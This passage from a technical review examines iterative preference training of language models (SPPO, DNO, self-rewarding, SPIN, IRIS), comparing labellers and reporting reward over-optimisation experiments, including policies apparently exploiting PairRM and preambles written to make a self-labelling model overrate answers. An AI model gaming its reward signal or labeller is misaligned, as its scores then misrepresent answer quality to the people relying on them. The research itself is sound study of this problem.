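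Another comparison casts more doubt on the ablations. Tsai and colleagues also tested different score gaps, using separate scripts and a cap of 2,000 updates per round. One of those runs used the standard two-point gap and kept both the teacher's answers and the earlier pairs. Its LC win rate was 37.7%, 6.2 points below the full run in the table, although its raw win rate was slightly higher, at 42.9%. A change of scripts, or chance, thus moved the LC win rate almost as much as removing the teacher's answers did. The evidence is strongest for reusing earlier pairs, because removing them lowered both win rates against both opponents in the matched comparison, but that comparison had only one run of each kind.

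### How many answers, and how large a gap

The number of answers the policy writes for each prompt had little effect on the LC win rate, which was 44.9% with one answer, 46.0% with three, 43.9% with five and 44.2% with seven. The number of selected pairs rose about tenfold, from 6,733 with one answer to 68,819 with seven.

In the run with one answer, every pair compared the policy's answer with GPT-4o's, so there was no self-play, yet the LC win rate was as high as in the full run. The run without teacher answers compared only the policy's own answers, and its LC win rate was about eight points lower. On this measure, learning from a stronger model's answers improved the policy more than self-play did. The raw win rates do not support that conclusion. They were 39.7% for the run with one answer and 40.9% for the run without teacher answers, a difference too small to show that self-play did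 more.

Raising the minimum score gap from one point to five also had little effect on the LC win rate, which stayed between 36.6% and 39.0% while the number of pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815. The harm from having fewer pairs may have cancelled out the benefit of clearer ones. A larger gap also changes what the policy learns to avoid, since the average losing response scored 3.7 with a one-point gap and 0.9 with a five-point gap.

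Tsai and colleagues always set a minimum gap, but Rosset and colleagues compared training with and without one in a single pass of ordinary DPO on UltraFeedback. Training on all 63,000 pairs gave a raw win rate of 9.6%, and keeping only the 42,000 with a clear gap gave 11.6%. That difference could be due to chance.

One SPPO run estimated win rates from only the two samples in the chosen pair, instead of all five. This two-sample run had a length-controlled (LC) win rate of 23.9% after one round and 26.9% after two, compared with 24.8% and 26.9% in the standard run. The third-round scores were also nearly equal, so rough estimates seem to be good enough.

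With two samples, the winner's and loser's estimated win rates always add up to 1, because each answer is compared only with itself and the other. Their targets in the SPPO loss are therefore equal in size and opposite in sign, and with η = 1000 they never exceed 250 in size. With five samples, the two targets can differ in size and can reach 400. The LC win rate hardly changed when two samples were used instead of five, so SPPO's advantage over iterative DPO, if it is real, probably does not come from how precisely its targets reflect each answer's win rate.

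### Fresh answers or simply more training?

A second round changes the answers, the reference policy and the number of updates. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind (not the Tang of RSPO) examined the effect of the newer answers. They trained policies with the IPO loss, either on a fixed set of preference pairs (offline) or on answers that the policy generated during training (online). A preference model trained on the same fixed pairs labelled the new answers, so the online runs used no additional human judgements.

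Online training nevertheless did better on all four datasets, which covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Its win rate was generally higher at the same KL divergence from the starting policy, and its peak win rate was also higher. Both kinds of training eventually made the policy worse. Tang and colleagues tested possible reasons for the gap. Neither the variety nor the quality of the offline answers explained it convincingly, and larger policies did not close it. Offline training did improve when the answers came from a model close to the starting policy. Policies trained offline were also better at telling which of two answers people would prefer, but they wrote worse answers than policies trained online. The study did not include the strongest models available in 2024, so the size of the gap may be different for current models.

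#### The same pairs in a different order

Rosset and colleagues collected the pairs from all three rounds of DNO, shuffled them, and trained the original model on the mixture in a single pass. This run included the later policies' answers from the start, but without the gradual progression between rounds. Its LC win rate was 18.6%, compared with 22.6% for the normal run, and its raw win rate was 18.3%, compared with 25.0%. The LC difference is borderline statistically significant, and the raw difference is clearly significant.

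Part of the benefit of rounds therefore seems to come from their order. A policy may learn more from pairs that match its current abilities, or it may need the newer reference policy. The result was reversed on MT-Bench, where the shuffled run scored 7.70 and the normal one 7.48, but a gap that small means little on that benchmark.

#### A new reference policy with old data

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, compared repeated rounds of DPO with and without new data. They began with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained by imitation and with the preference pairs in UltraFeedback. In the main version, the current policy wrote 16 new answers to each prompt before each round. An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored these answers and the original winner, and the highest-scoring one became the new winner.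 The control version used the original pairs in every round and renewed only the reference policy.

The version with new winners beat the control on 52.4% of prompts after one round and on 54.1% after two. Each policy wrote eight answers to a prompt, and the policy with the highest-scoring answer won. These margins are small, and the measurement favours the new data because the reward model that scored the answers had also chosen the new winners.

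Kim and colleagues also compared the two-round policy with one trained once on the original pairs, and the two-round policy won 58.6% of the time. Its lead was less than half as large over the control trained for two rounds on the original pairs, so a second pass over those pairs with a new reference policy probably accounts for some of the improvement. Besides being freshly sampled, each new winning response had the advantage of being the best of 17 candidates according to the reward model.

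After the second round with new answers, accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.6% on IFEval and from 80.8% to 77.0% on GSM8K. Kim and colleagues find no consistent evidence that the policy was exploiting the reward model, but the fall on IFEval is too large to dismiss as a minor fluctuation. They do not report these scores for the two-round control, so the new answers may not have caused the declines.

### How often the answers need refreshing

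Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often the model that writes the training answers was brought up to date. At Meta, they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on 1,000 real user prompts for up to 1,500 updates, with the reward model Athene-RM-8B as labeller. In the offline run, the original Llama wrote all the answers. In the others, a copy of the current policy replaced it after every ten, five or single updates. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each judged the results:

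| Answer-writing model replaced | AlpacaEval LC, GPT-4-Turbo | AlpacaEval LC, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-Turbo | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3 | 21.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Never | 53.2 | 38.3 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Every 10 updates | 81.6 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Every 5 updates | 78.7 | 60.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Every update | 83.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |

This is the strongest evidence that fresh answers help. The offline run used the starting model's own answers and the same labeller, so its lower score cannot come from training on another model's text. On AlpacaEval, fresh answers add more than 20 points with either judge. They also matter more than the choice of training loss. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward with the average for its prompt, reached 75.2% with fresh answers throughout and GPT-4-Turbo as judge. That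 is about 8 points below DPO with fresh answers and 22 above DPO without them.

Replacing the answer-writing model every ten updates was nearly as good as replacing it after every update, except on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as judge, where the score was 7.4 points lower. Lanchantin and colleagues tested an interval of 100 updates on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers. On Math500, the offline run solved 53.7% of the problems, the 100-update run 58.9%, and the fully online run 58.7%.

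Methods such as SPPO and DNO replace the model that generates answers much less often. An SPPO round has about 313 updates. In Tsai and colleagues' Mistral run with GPT-4o as labeller, the new pairs alone would fill between 850 and 2,000 updates a round. Dividing Lanchantin and colleagues' 1,500 updates into three rounds would mean replacing the model every 500 updates, far beyond the intervals they tried on chat prompts. Their small prompt set may also exaggerate the benefit of fresh answers. With only 1,000 prompts, the offline run had to reuse the same prompts many times while the answers stayed at the starting model's level, whereas an SPPO round uses each prompt only once.

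### Controls still missing

The SPPO runs lack a control that trains for one long round on all the prompts, but that control would also remove the changes of reference policy. A closer test would keep those changes and vary only which model generates the answers in rounds two and three, using the current policy in one run and the original model in the other. Kim and colleagues come closest to this test, but their control reused old pairs instead of sampling new answers from the original model.

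Tsai and colleagues name two comparisons they did not run. The first is ordinary DPO with the same training budget as their ablations. The second would train the original model only on the pairs from round one of DNO, with the number of updates, prompt coverage and selection rule matched to the full run. If the resulting model did as well as the one trained for three rounds, the gain would come from the teacher's answers and scores, not from repetition.

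Repeating runs with different random seeds is just as important, because two versions of full DNO differed by six points. Each run takes 35 to 45 hours on the four processors Tsai and colleagues used, so five repeats of one setting would take between seven and ten days.

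## Experiments that change the labeller

Tsai and colleagues' runs with open-weight labellers do not isolate the labeller's effect, because the teacher's answers may still have come from GPT-4o. Experiments without a teacher show the labeller's effect more clearly.

### A labeller that can represent cycles

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* introduced the general preference model (GPM), which combines features of a reward model and of PairRM. Like a reward model, it reads one answer at a time. But it turns the answer into a list of numbers, an embedding, instead of a single score, and a fixed formula compares the embeddings of two answers. In the simplest version, an answer's embedding is a point on a circle at angle θ, and the score for A over B is

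s(A, B) = sin(θ_A − θ_B)

As with PairRM, the logistic curve turns this score into the probability that A beats B.

Suppose answers A, B and C sit at 240°, 120° and 0° on a circle. A is 120° ahead of B, B is 120° ahead of C, and C is 120° ahead of A, since 0° is the same point as 360°. Each pair has a score of 0.87, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.70. If all the answers lie within half a circle, the one further round wins each comparison, and the result is an ordinary ranking. The full model uses several circles and weights them according to the prompt. With enough circles, it can reproduce any set of pairwise preferences.

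The GPM also needs less compute than PairRM and is more consistent. Comparing five answers takes five forward passes instead of 20, and swapping the order of two answers changes only the sign of the score.

On cycles built from UltraFeedback ratings, the GPM predicted every preference correctly, while a reward model scored between 50% and 63%. No ranking can get more than two of the three preferences in a three-way cycle right, so 63% is close to a reward model's limit. The GPM can therefore store cycles, but it may not recognise new ones, because the datasets had only 216 to 363 examples each and the test pairs came from the same data as the training pairs. On RewardBench, which tests ordinary preferences, the GPM scored 82.3% against the reward model's 74.9% with Gemma-2B as the base model, and 91.9% against 90.6% with Llama 3.1 8B.

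The same paper then compared both kinds of labeller in three rounds of training that started from Llama 3 8B Instruct. One set of runs used SPPO, and the other used general preference optimisation (GPO), which replaces the estimated win rate in SPPO's loss with the average of the scores s. These scores are log-odds, so they grow without limit as a verdict approaches certainty. Raising the probability from 0.6 to 0.99 makes SPPO's target about five times as large and GPO's about 11 times as large. With a reward model as labeller, an answer's average score is its reward minus the average reward of the samples, so GPO becomes ordinary reward-based training.

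Each cell in the table gives the length-controlled (LC) win rate on AlpacaEval, followed by the raw win rate. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the starting model scores 23.07 / 23.34. Response length is measured in characters after round three.

| Labeller | Training | GPT-4-Turbo, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | GPT-4o-mini, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B reward model | SPPO | 31.95 / 31.59 | 36.00 / 36.77 | 40.01 / 42.12 | 48.84 / 46.09 | 59.77 / 58.41 | 66.81 / 67.14 | 2,136 |
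| 2B GPM | SPPO | 30.87 / 32.48 | 34.54 / 40.76 | 36.06 / 45.61 | 48.09 / 49.15 | 56.63 / 63.53 | 60.77 / 70.91 | 2,498 |
| 2B reward model | GPO | 34.01 / 33.08 | 38.90 / 39.90 | 42.21 / 44.20 | 53.15 / 49.94 | 66.19 / 64.88 | 71.75 / 71.68 | 2,151 |
| 2B GPM | GPO | 35.27 / 37.95 | 36.77 / 42.96 | 37.74 / 48.25 | 55.66 / 57.12 | 61.11 / 67.78 | 64.52 / 74.78 | 2,582 |
| 8B reward model | SPPO | 32.20 / 27.83 | 39.75 / 36.95 | 42.55 / 40.92 | 45.24 / 36.95 | 56.24 / 50.36 | 63.71 / 58.38 | 1,948 |
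| 8B GPM | SPPO | 33.48 / 30.85 | 37.93 / 38.38 | 39.45 / 41.64 | 46.84 / 41.42 | 58.03 / 56.07 | 61.64 / 63.42 | 2,385 |
| 8B reward model | GPO | 36.32 / 30.37 | 41.79 / 40.11 | 40.37 / 38.56 | 49.77 / 40.26 | 60.75 / 56.30 | 62.63 / 59.17 | 1,969 |
| 8B GPM | GPO | 36.00 / 33.19 | 40.81 / 42.80 | 38.98 / 41.54 | 53.12 / 46.64 | 59.86 / 60.37 | 62.51 / 67.48 | 3,249 |

After round three, with either judge, the GPM leads on raw win rate in all four comparisons and the reward model leads on length-controlled win rate in all four. Two independent win rates near 40% would need to differ by about 4.8 points for the gap to be significant. Several gaps are that large with GPT-4o-mini as judge, but none are with GPT-4-Turbo.

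Answer length explains the split. Policies trained with the GPM write answers 17% to 65% longer than policies trained with the reward model. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* suggests that the GPM may reward answers that cover more sides of a question. The MT-Bench scores give little support to this idea. Training by GPO with the 8B GPM produced the longest answers, but the score fell from 8.03 to 7.54, the lowest of any run.

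Correcting GPO for length by dividing each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length did not help either. After one round with the 2B GPM, the answers were as long as before, and the LC win rate with GPT-4o-mini as judge was 45.6%, compared with 55.7% for plain GPO. The paper counts this as a sign that the correction can help, but it compares the corrected runs only with each other.

A reward model cannot represent cyclic preferences, yet it produced the higher LC win rates. These runs therefore provide no evidence that representing them improves the policy.

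The labeller's measured accuracy also mattered surprisingly little. The 8B reward model scores almost 16 points higher than the 2B one on RewardBench. Under SPPO, its policy scored 2.5 LC points higher but 1.2 raw points lower than the 2B model's, and under GPO it scored lower on both measures. The much smaller PairRM had taken the same starting model to 38.8% in Wu and colleagues' runs. One likely reason is that RewardBench includes many pairs with a clear right answer, while during training the labeller ranks five answers from one policy, which are much closer in quality.

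### Confident verdicts on near-identical answers

Five answers from one policy to the same prompt often say much the same thing. Chen and colleagues used S-SPPO's embedding model to measure the similarity between the winners and losers in SPPO's pairs, and compared it with how far PairRM's estimated win rates were from one half. Pairs with a similarity above 0.9 could still get extreme win rates, and two other embedding models showed the same pattern.

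If all five sampled answers are equally good, each should have a win rate of one half. But if PairRM gives two of them win rates of 0.9 and 0.1, SPPO sets targets of +400 and −400, the largest that five samples allow. The upward and downward pushes largely cancel where the two texts share wording, so the remaining push acts on details that differ, such as a closing pleasantry or the order of a list. A pair with a real but modest difference in quality, and win rates of 0.6 and 0.4, gets targets only a quarter as large.

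The evidence for miscalibration is imperfect. SPPO pairs the highest- and lowest-ranked of five answers, which favours large margins with any noisy labeller. The analysis also uses no human judgements, and two answers can have nearly the same embedding even when one contains a wrong date.

S-SPPO moves win rates towards one half as the two responses in a pair become more similar. A target of +400 becomes +200 at a similarity of 0.5 and +20 at 0.95. This matters because it shifts training weight from near-duplicates to pairs that differ. Shrinking every target by the same factor would change little, because the optimiser rescales its steps.

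A target can shrink to zero but never change sign, so a mistake by the embedding model weakens the training signal without reversing it. This matters in mathematics, where a right answer and a wrong one can differ by only a minus sign. On GSM8K, S-SPPO's Llama policy scored 78.9% and SPPO's 78.2%, so the weaker signal did no visible harm there. Similarity is the same in both directions, so the adjusted probabilities for two answers still add up to 1. SPPO's theorem therefore applies to the adjusted game, although that game's equilibrium may differ from the equilibrium of PairRM's original preferences.

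Chen and colleagues tested the smaller targets and S-SPPO's extra loss term, which separates the policy's internal representations of the two answers, on their own and together. They report these LC win rates for Llama 3 8B Instruct:

| Version | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component (SPPO) | 35.69 | 42.24 | 44.79 |
| Smaller targets only | 38.39 | 43.91 | 46.16 |
| Separate representations only | 37.01 | 43.79 | 45.20 |
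| Both (S-SPPO) | 38.18 | 44.77 | 47.46 |

The order in round three matches the method's prediction, and smaller targets alone account for about half of the gain. But the whole range is only 2.7 points, which chance could produce, and the first row comes from Wu and colleagues' released models, so differences between the two groups' training runs may also contribute. Measuring similarity adds about five seconds to a 66-minute round, so the improvement, if real, takes little extra time.

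### When the policy labels its own answers

Yuan and colleagues' Self-Rewarding Language Models uses DPO to train the same network that grades the answers, so the labeller changes every round. According to figures that Chen and colleagues reproduce, a 70-billion-parameter model reached raw win rates of 9.94%, 15.38% and 20.44% against GPT-4-Turbo after rounds one, two and three. Its average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, and without length-controlled win rates it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from length.

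*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checks the policy's labels against GPT-5, which serves as an oracle. In the main experiments, which concern safety, the policy answers questions, some of them harmful requests, and labels each answer safe or unsafe. GPT-5 judges the same answers. The paper measures answer quality as the share of answers that GPT-5 accepts, and also reports the share of labels on which the policy and GPT-5 agree.

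Over three rounds of training, Llama 3.1 8B's answer quality rose from 89.9% to 92.2%. Its agreement with GPT-5 rose from 84.8% to 91.1%, so it also became a better labeller. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B started with almost the same answer quality, 88.6%, but only 71.8% agreement. After three rounds of the same training, its quality fell to 45.4% and its agreement to 44.4%.

To find out whether the labels were responsible, Zhu and colleagues changed only the first round's labels. They used GPT-5's verdicts to choose which labels to correct or corrupt. With enough corrections, Llama 3.1 8B finished at 95.6%, compared with 92.2% when it used its own labels. When they corrupted labels until agreement with GPT-5 was 80.6%, quality barely changed over three rounds. At 72.1% agreement, quality fell by 13.3 points, and at 17.0% agreement, it ended at 11.6%. Corrections also helped the 3B model, which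 improved for a round or two once agreement exceeded about 77%. The same model could therefore improve or collapse depending on how good its first labels were, and the threshold differed between the two models.

A bad choice of prompts can do similar damage even if the labels don't change. Training Llama 3.1 8B mainly on prompts where it disagreed most with GPT-5 lowered its answer quality to 74.5%. Short preambles lowered it to 71.3%. Another model had learned to write these preambles so that the policy would overrate its answers.

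### A guarantee about confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove that repeated self-rewarding is stable, which seems to conflict with the collapse of the 3B model. Their theorem covers a simplified version with no grading, in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the policy already gives it. The ideal update then raises every answer's probability to a fixed power greater than 1 and rescales the results to sum to 1.

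If a policy gives three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the power is 2, the probabilities after one round are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. After three rounds, the first answer has a probability of 0.98. If the second answer was correct, the policy now gives it less than 2% of the time.

The theorem limits how often the final policy fails to give its own favourite answer a probability above 1 − δ. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the limit after T rounds is

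1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here n is the number of answer pairs per round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between a favourite answer and its closest rival. κ₀ is the average over prompts of 1/p, where p is the probability that the starting policy gives to its favourite answer. The constant c is the lowest probability that any policy in the run gives to its favourite on any prompt.

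The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially as rounds accumulate. Fu and colleagues conclude that repetition overcomes a poor start, which they call a "theoretical safeguard against model collapse". However, c covers the starting policy too, so 1/c is at least as large as κ₀. The term 1/√c never shrinks and is at least as large as √κ₀, so extra rounds can at most halve the limit. The limit is also far too loose to use for long answers. If the favourite answer has 400 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, 1/c is at least 10¹²⁰, and n would have to be of that order.

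Even a tight version of the proof would concern only the probability that the policy assigns to its most likely answer. That probability can become very high even when the answer is bad, so the proof is compatible with the collapse that Zhu and colleagues observed.

### Dataset answers as automatic winners

SPIN always counts the dataset's answer as the winner, so it needs no labeller, but its training signal fades as the policy's answers become more like the dataset's. Its usual loss has the same form as DPO's. At the start of a round every log-ratio is zero, so each pair pushes the probability of the dataset's answer up and that of the policy's answer down with equal strength. Once the policy matches the dataset's distribution, any given answer is equally likely to be the winner or the loser, so the pushes cancel over many pairs and leave only sampling noise. Liao, Wu and colleagues (2026),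 in *IRIS*, attribute SPIN's instability in later rounds to this.

Interpolative Rényi iterative self-play (IRIS) keeps SPIN's pairs and changes the loss. One term rewards higher log-ratios on the dataset's answers, and a separate term penalises higher log-ratios on the policy's own. SPIN's loss, like DPO's, can improve while both kinds of answer become less probable. In the first round, SPIN made the dataset's answers less probable, while IRIS made them more probable. In IRIS, an adjustable parameter, α, controls how strongly training concentrates on the answers with the most extreme log-ratios. α is large when the policy is far from the dataset and falls towards 1 as they converge.

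Liao and colleagues ran SPIN and IRIS for five rounds on Zephyr-7B, with 50,000 prompts and answers from UltraChat200k, and averaged the scores on ten benchmarks. The starting model scored 38.35%. SPIN peaked at 41.17% in round three and fell to 40.77% in round four. IRIS rose every round, scoring 40.90%, 43.12%, 43.77%, 44.28% and 44.57%. Almost half of IRIS's total gain came from IFEval, where the starting model scored 3%. The paper states that every self-play method beat ordinary imitation of all 200,000 answers, but imitation scored 41.99%, above SPIN's best score.

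From round two onwards, IRIS gained 2.2, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 points, which is consistent with a fading signal. It also fits the mathematics. The lowest value the IRIS loss can reach in any round is −D/α, where D is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far the dataset's distribution is from the policy's at the start of the round. No further gain is possible once D is zero. IRIS uses the signal better than SPIN does, but both methods have the same end point.

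That end point depends on who wrote the dataset. Liao and colleagues call the answers human-annotated, but ChatGPT generated UltraChat's conversations, so the policy in these runs was learning to write like ChatGPT.

Using new losing answers in the second round helped, even though the winning answers stayed the same. The average levelled off at about 42.1% with five passes over the first round's pairs, but reached 43.1% with two rounds of two passes each.

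### A fixed labeller or one that changes with the policy

PairRM has different abilities from a policy that labels its own answers, and it stays fixed while the policy changes. Zhu and colleagues isolated the effect of keeping the labeller fixed by using a frozen copy of the starting policy as labeller, so both networks began with the same accuracy. The policy still trained and wrote new answers every round.

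The comparison used Llama 3.1 8B. Both arrangements shared a first round with corrupted labels, then used uncorrupted labels in rounds two and three. The table gives the further change in answer quality over those two rounds, in percentage points.

| First-round agreement with GPT-5 | Policy labels its own answers | Frozen copy labels them |
|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | −1.6 | about 0 |
| 76.3% | −7.2 | about 0 |
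| 72.1% | −12.8 | −0.1 |
| 67.8% | −9.2 | −0.4 |
| 17.0% | −48.8 | −6.0 |

The first round has the same effect on both policies, and at the two highest levels of agreement it still raised answer quality by one or two points. After that, the frozen copy keeps labelling as well as it did at the start, because it never trained on the corrupted labels. The policy that labels its own answers did train on them, so it labels less accurately, and training on its new labels makes it worse again. This feedback causes most of the damage after the first round.

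Freezing the labeller makes labels less accurate when the policy would have improved at labelling. In a run without corruption, the frozen copy's agreement with GPT-5 stayed at 84.8%, while that of the policy's own labels rose to 91.1%. Answer quality differed only slightly, at 91.5% with the frozen copy and 92.2% without it. Llama reached 95.6% with corrected labels, which suggests that more accurate labels would have helped more than either arrangement did.

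Freezing a labeller also does not prevent its existing errors from doing harm. When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B mainly on prompts that it labelled badly, labels from a frozen copy of the model lowered answer quality from 86.6% to 79.1% in the first round, and quality then stayed near that level. These are single runs on a safety task, and the frozen labeller was a copy of the policy rather than a separately trained model such as PairRM. The same reasoning should still apply to PairRM, whose parameters also stay fixed during SPPO. Its errors cannot grow through feedback from the policy's training, but they persist in every round, and a policy that trains against them for long enough may learn to exploit them.

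## Experiments on over-optimising the labeller

Over-optimisation occurs when the labeller's score keeps rising while answer quality stalls or falls. Detecting it requires a second measure of quality that plays no part in training. People could provide this measure, but tracking a whole training run takes a great many judgements, so most experiments use a large reward model instead.

### The gold-model test

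Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the standard version of this test in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the answer it scored higher. They trained much smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these labels and then optimised a policy against a proxy. Because the gold model can score any number of answers, they could compare the gold and proxy scores as the policy moved away from its starting point.

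They optimised in two ways. PPO changes the policy's parameters. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy alone, draws n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. With both methods the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score follows

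best-of-n: d(α − βd)

PPO: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. With invented values of 0.6 for α and 0.1 for β, the best-of-n gain peaks at 0.9 when the KL divergence is 9, and has vanished by 36. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training but over-optimised by about the same amount. A KL penalty acted like early stopping, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds for SPPO, the loss's weak pull towards the previous policy gives little more protection than a shorter run would.

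Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons behind the proxy, M. Their theory treats the quality of each answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The gain over the starting policy is then at most

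σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows. Once K exceeds that term, moving the policy further cannot raise the limit. Self-play with a fixed labeller tends to increase K from round to round but leaves M unchanged.

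The number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The peak gold score rose roughly linearly with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well. Both curves flatten quickly as M grows. Doubling M from 300,000 to 600,000 raises √(log M) by less than 3%.

SPPO's users cannot tell from the formula when to stop. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the second term is about 13, but Gao and colleagues found that PPO needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. Aouad and colleagues also only selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy.

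### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its policies can still follow the same curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a related loss called SLiC. They varied the strength of the KL constraint and used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference. Many runs with a weak constraint peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data.

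Those runs used a fixed dataset. Generating fresh answers through self-play would not necessarily prevent the decline, which also appeared in Google DeepMind's online runs. Fresh answers also cannot correct a labeller that gives bad answers high scores.

IPO was the least prone to over-optimisation in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with it showed little or none. In the SPPO experiments, however, IPO showed the clearest signs of over-optimisation. This may be partly because Wu and colleagues used PairRM to choose the training settings, which favours settings that exploit PairRM.

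### Four rounds with a retrained reward model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, extended the gold-model test to four rounds. Their gold model has 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million, and the proxies 70 or 160 million. In each round, the latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions and the gold model picks the better one. A new proxy learns from these choices, and the policy then trains against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran one configuration with four random seeds and the rest with eight.

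In the best configuration, each new proxy was trained on the comparisons from all rounds so far, and the policy restarted each round from the original model, which had been trained only by imitation. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. In round one, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but in round four it stayed positive. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. In every round, the distribution of proxy scores also moved away from the distribution of gold scores at high KL divergence, a mismatch that the averages partly hid.

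By round four, this proxy had been trained on 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, so the larger dataset could explain some of the improvement. It cannot explain all of it, because proxies trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also avoided the collapse. This suggests that labels on the current policy's answers help even when the amount of data stays the same.

Continuing from the previous round's policy worked much worse than restarting. These runs over-optimised again in round two and never recovered, although each round used a new proxy and new labels. Their average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. Runs that handled the data the same way but restarted the policy improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's answers had become too uniform for further training to improve them. They also tried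 starting each round partway between the previous round's initial and final parameters. Results improved steadily on average, but the most over-optimised seeds did not recover.

#### What carries over to a fixed labeller

SPPO continues from the previous policy, as the unsuccessful runs did, and never retrains PairRM. It therefore more closely resembles the first round of Wolf and colleagues' experiment, in which the policy moves further and further while the reward model stays the same. The narrowing gap in that experiment is no reason to expect SPPO's later rounds to be safer than its first.

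The size of the collapse is a poor guide to how SPPO would behave. A 70-million-parameter proxy with 1,000 comparisons is probably a much weaker labeller than PairRM. PPO also ran for 6,000 steps in every round, while all three rounds of SPPO together have about 940 updates. Wu and colleagues don't report KL divergences for their policies, so we can't tell how far SPPO had moved along the curve.

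Wolf and colleagues did not test a fixed proxy over several rounds. Their experiment would be much closer to SPPO if it kept the first round's proxy and continued from the latest policy each round. The gold model would then show when the policy began to get worse.

### Did SPPO over-optimise PairRM?

The SPPO experiments had no gold model, but they used both PairRM and GPT-4 to compare the finished policies. By round three, PairRM ranks IPO's policy above SPPO's, while the GPT-4-based judge on AlpacaEval clearly ranks SPPO's higher. PairRM also ranks each round of IPO above the one before, while IPO's length-controlled win rate falls after round one. This resembles the gold-model curves after their peak, although IPO's raw win rate falls only in round three, and by less than a point.

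Wu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to IPO's longer answers, which they believe exploit a length bias in PairRM. Their own re-ranking results give this explanation little support, because PairRM tended to pick shorter answers from both Snorkel's model and the original Mistral. PairRM's limit of about 300 words per answer also cuts off most of the extra text in IPO's answers.

PairRM may instead rank IPO's answers higher because of something in their openings, such as a confident tone or a promise of detail, that tends to lead to a long text. IPO would still be exploiting PairRM, but switching to a labeller without a length bias might not fix the problem.

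#### The best-of-16 argument

Wu and colleagues conclude that SPPO did not over-optimise PairRM. They argue that choosing the best of 16 answers with PairRM still improves the trained policy's results:

| Policy | LC, single answer | LC, best of 16 | LC gain | Raw gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Mistral | 17.11 | 22.45 | 5.34 | 3.22 |
| Snorkel's DPO | 26.39 | 29.97 | 3.58 | 4.64 |
| SPPO, round 1 | 24.79 | 28.71 | 3.92 | 4.26 |
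| SPPO, round 2 | 26.89 | 31.23 | 4.34 | 4.50 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.53 | 32.13 | 3.60 | 3.92 |

These gains show that PairRM can still rank better answers above worse ones among samples from a single policy. But training may have given all 16 answers the same fault. If they are all padded with repetition, PairRM can still improve the result by picking the best one, but that answer will be padded too, and the gain won't reveal that an earlier policy wrote more concisely.

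Re-ranking is also mild optimisation, with a KL divergence of at most 1.8 from the policy that wrote the answers. A small further step can help even when the many steps before it did some harm.

The test can distinguish little between the models in the table. Snorkel's DPO model gains as much from re-ranking as SPPO does, although Wu and colleagues criticise DPO for its long answers. IPO would be the most useful comparison because they say it did exploit PairRM, but they report no best-of-16 score for it. If IPO gained as much as SPPO, re-ranking could not rule out over-optimisation.

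Their conclusion may still be right for these three rounds. SPPO's LC win rate kept rising on both starting models, which is more direct evidence than re-ranking. But on Llama, the later AlpacaEval gains did not carry over to Arena-Hard, so the evidence that quality was still rising in round three depends on the benchmark.

### Penalising length

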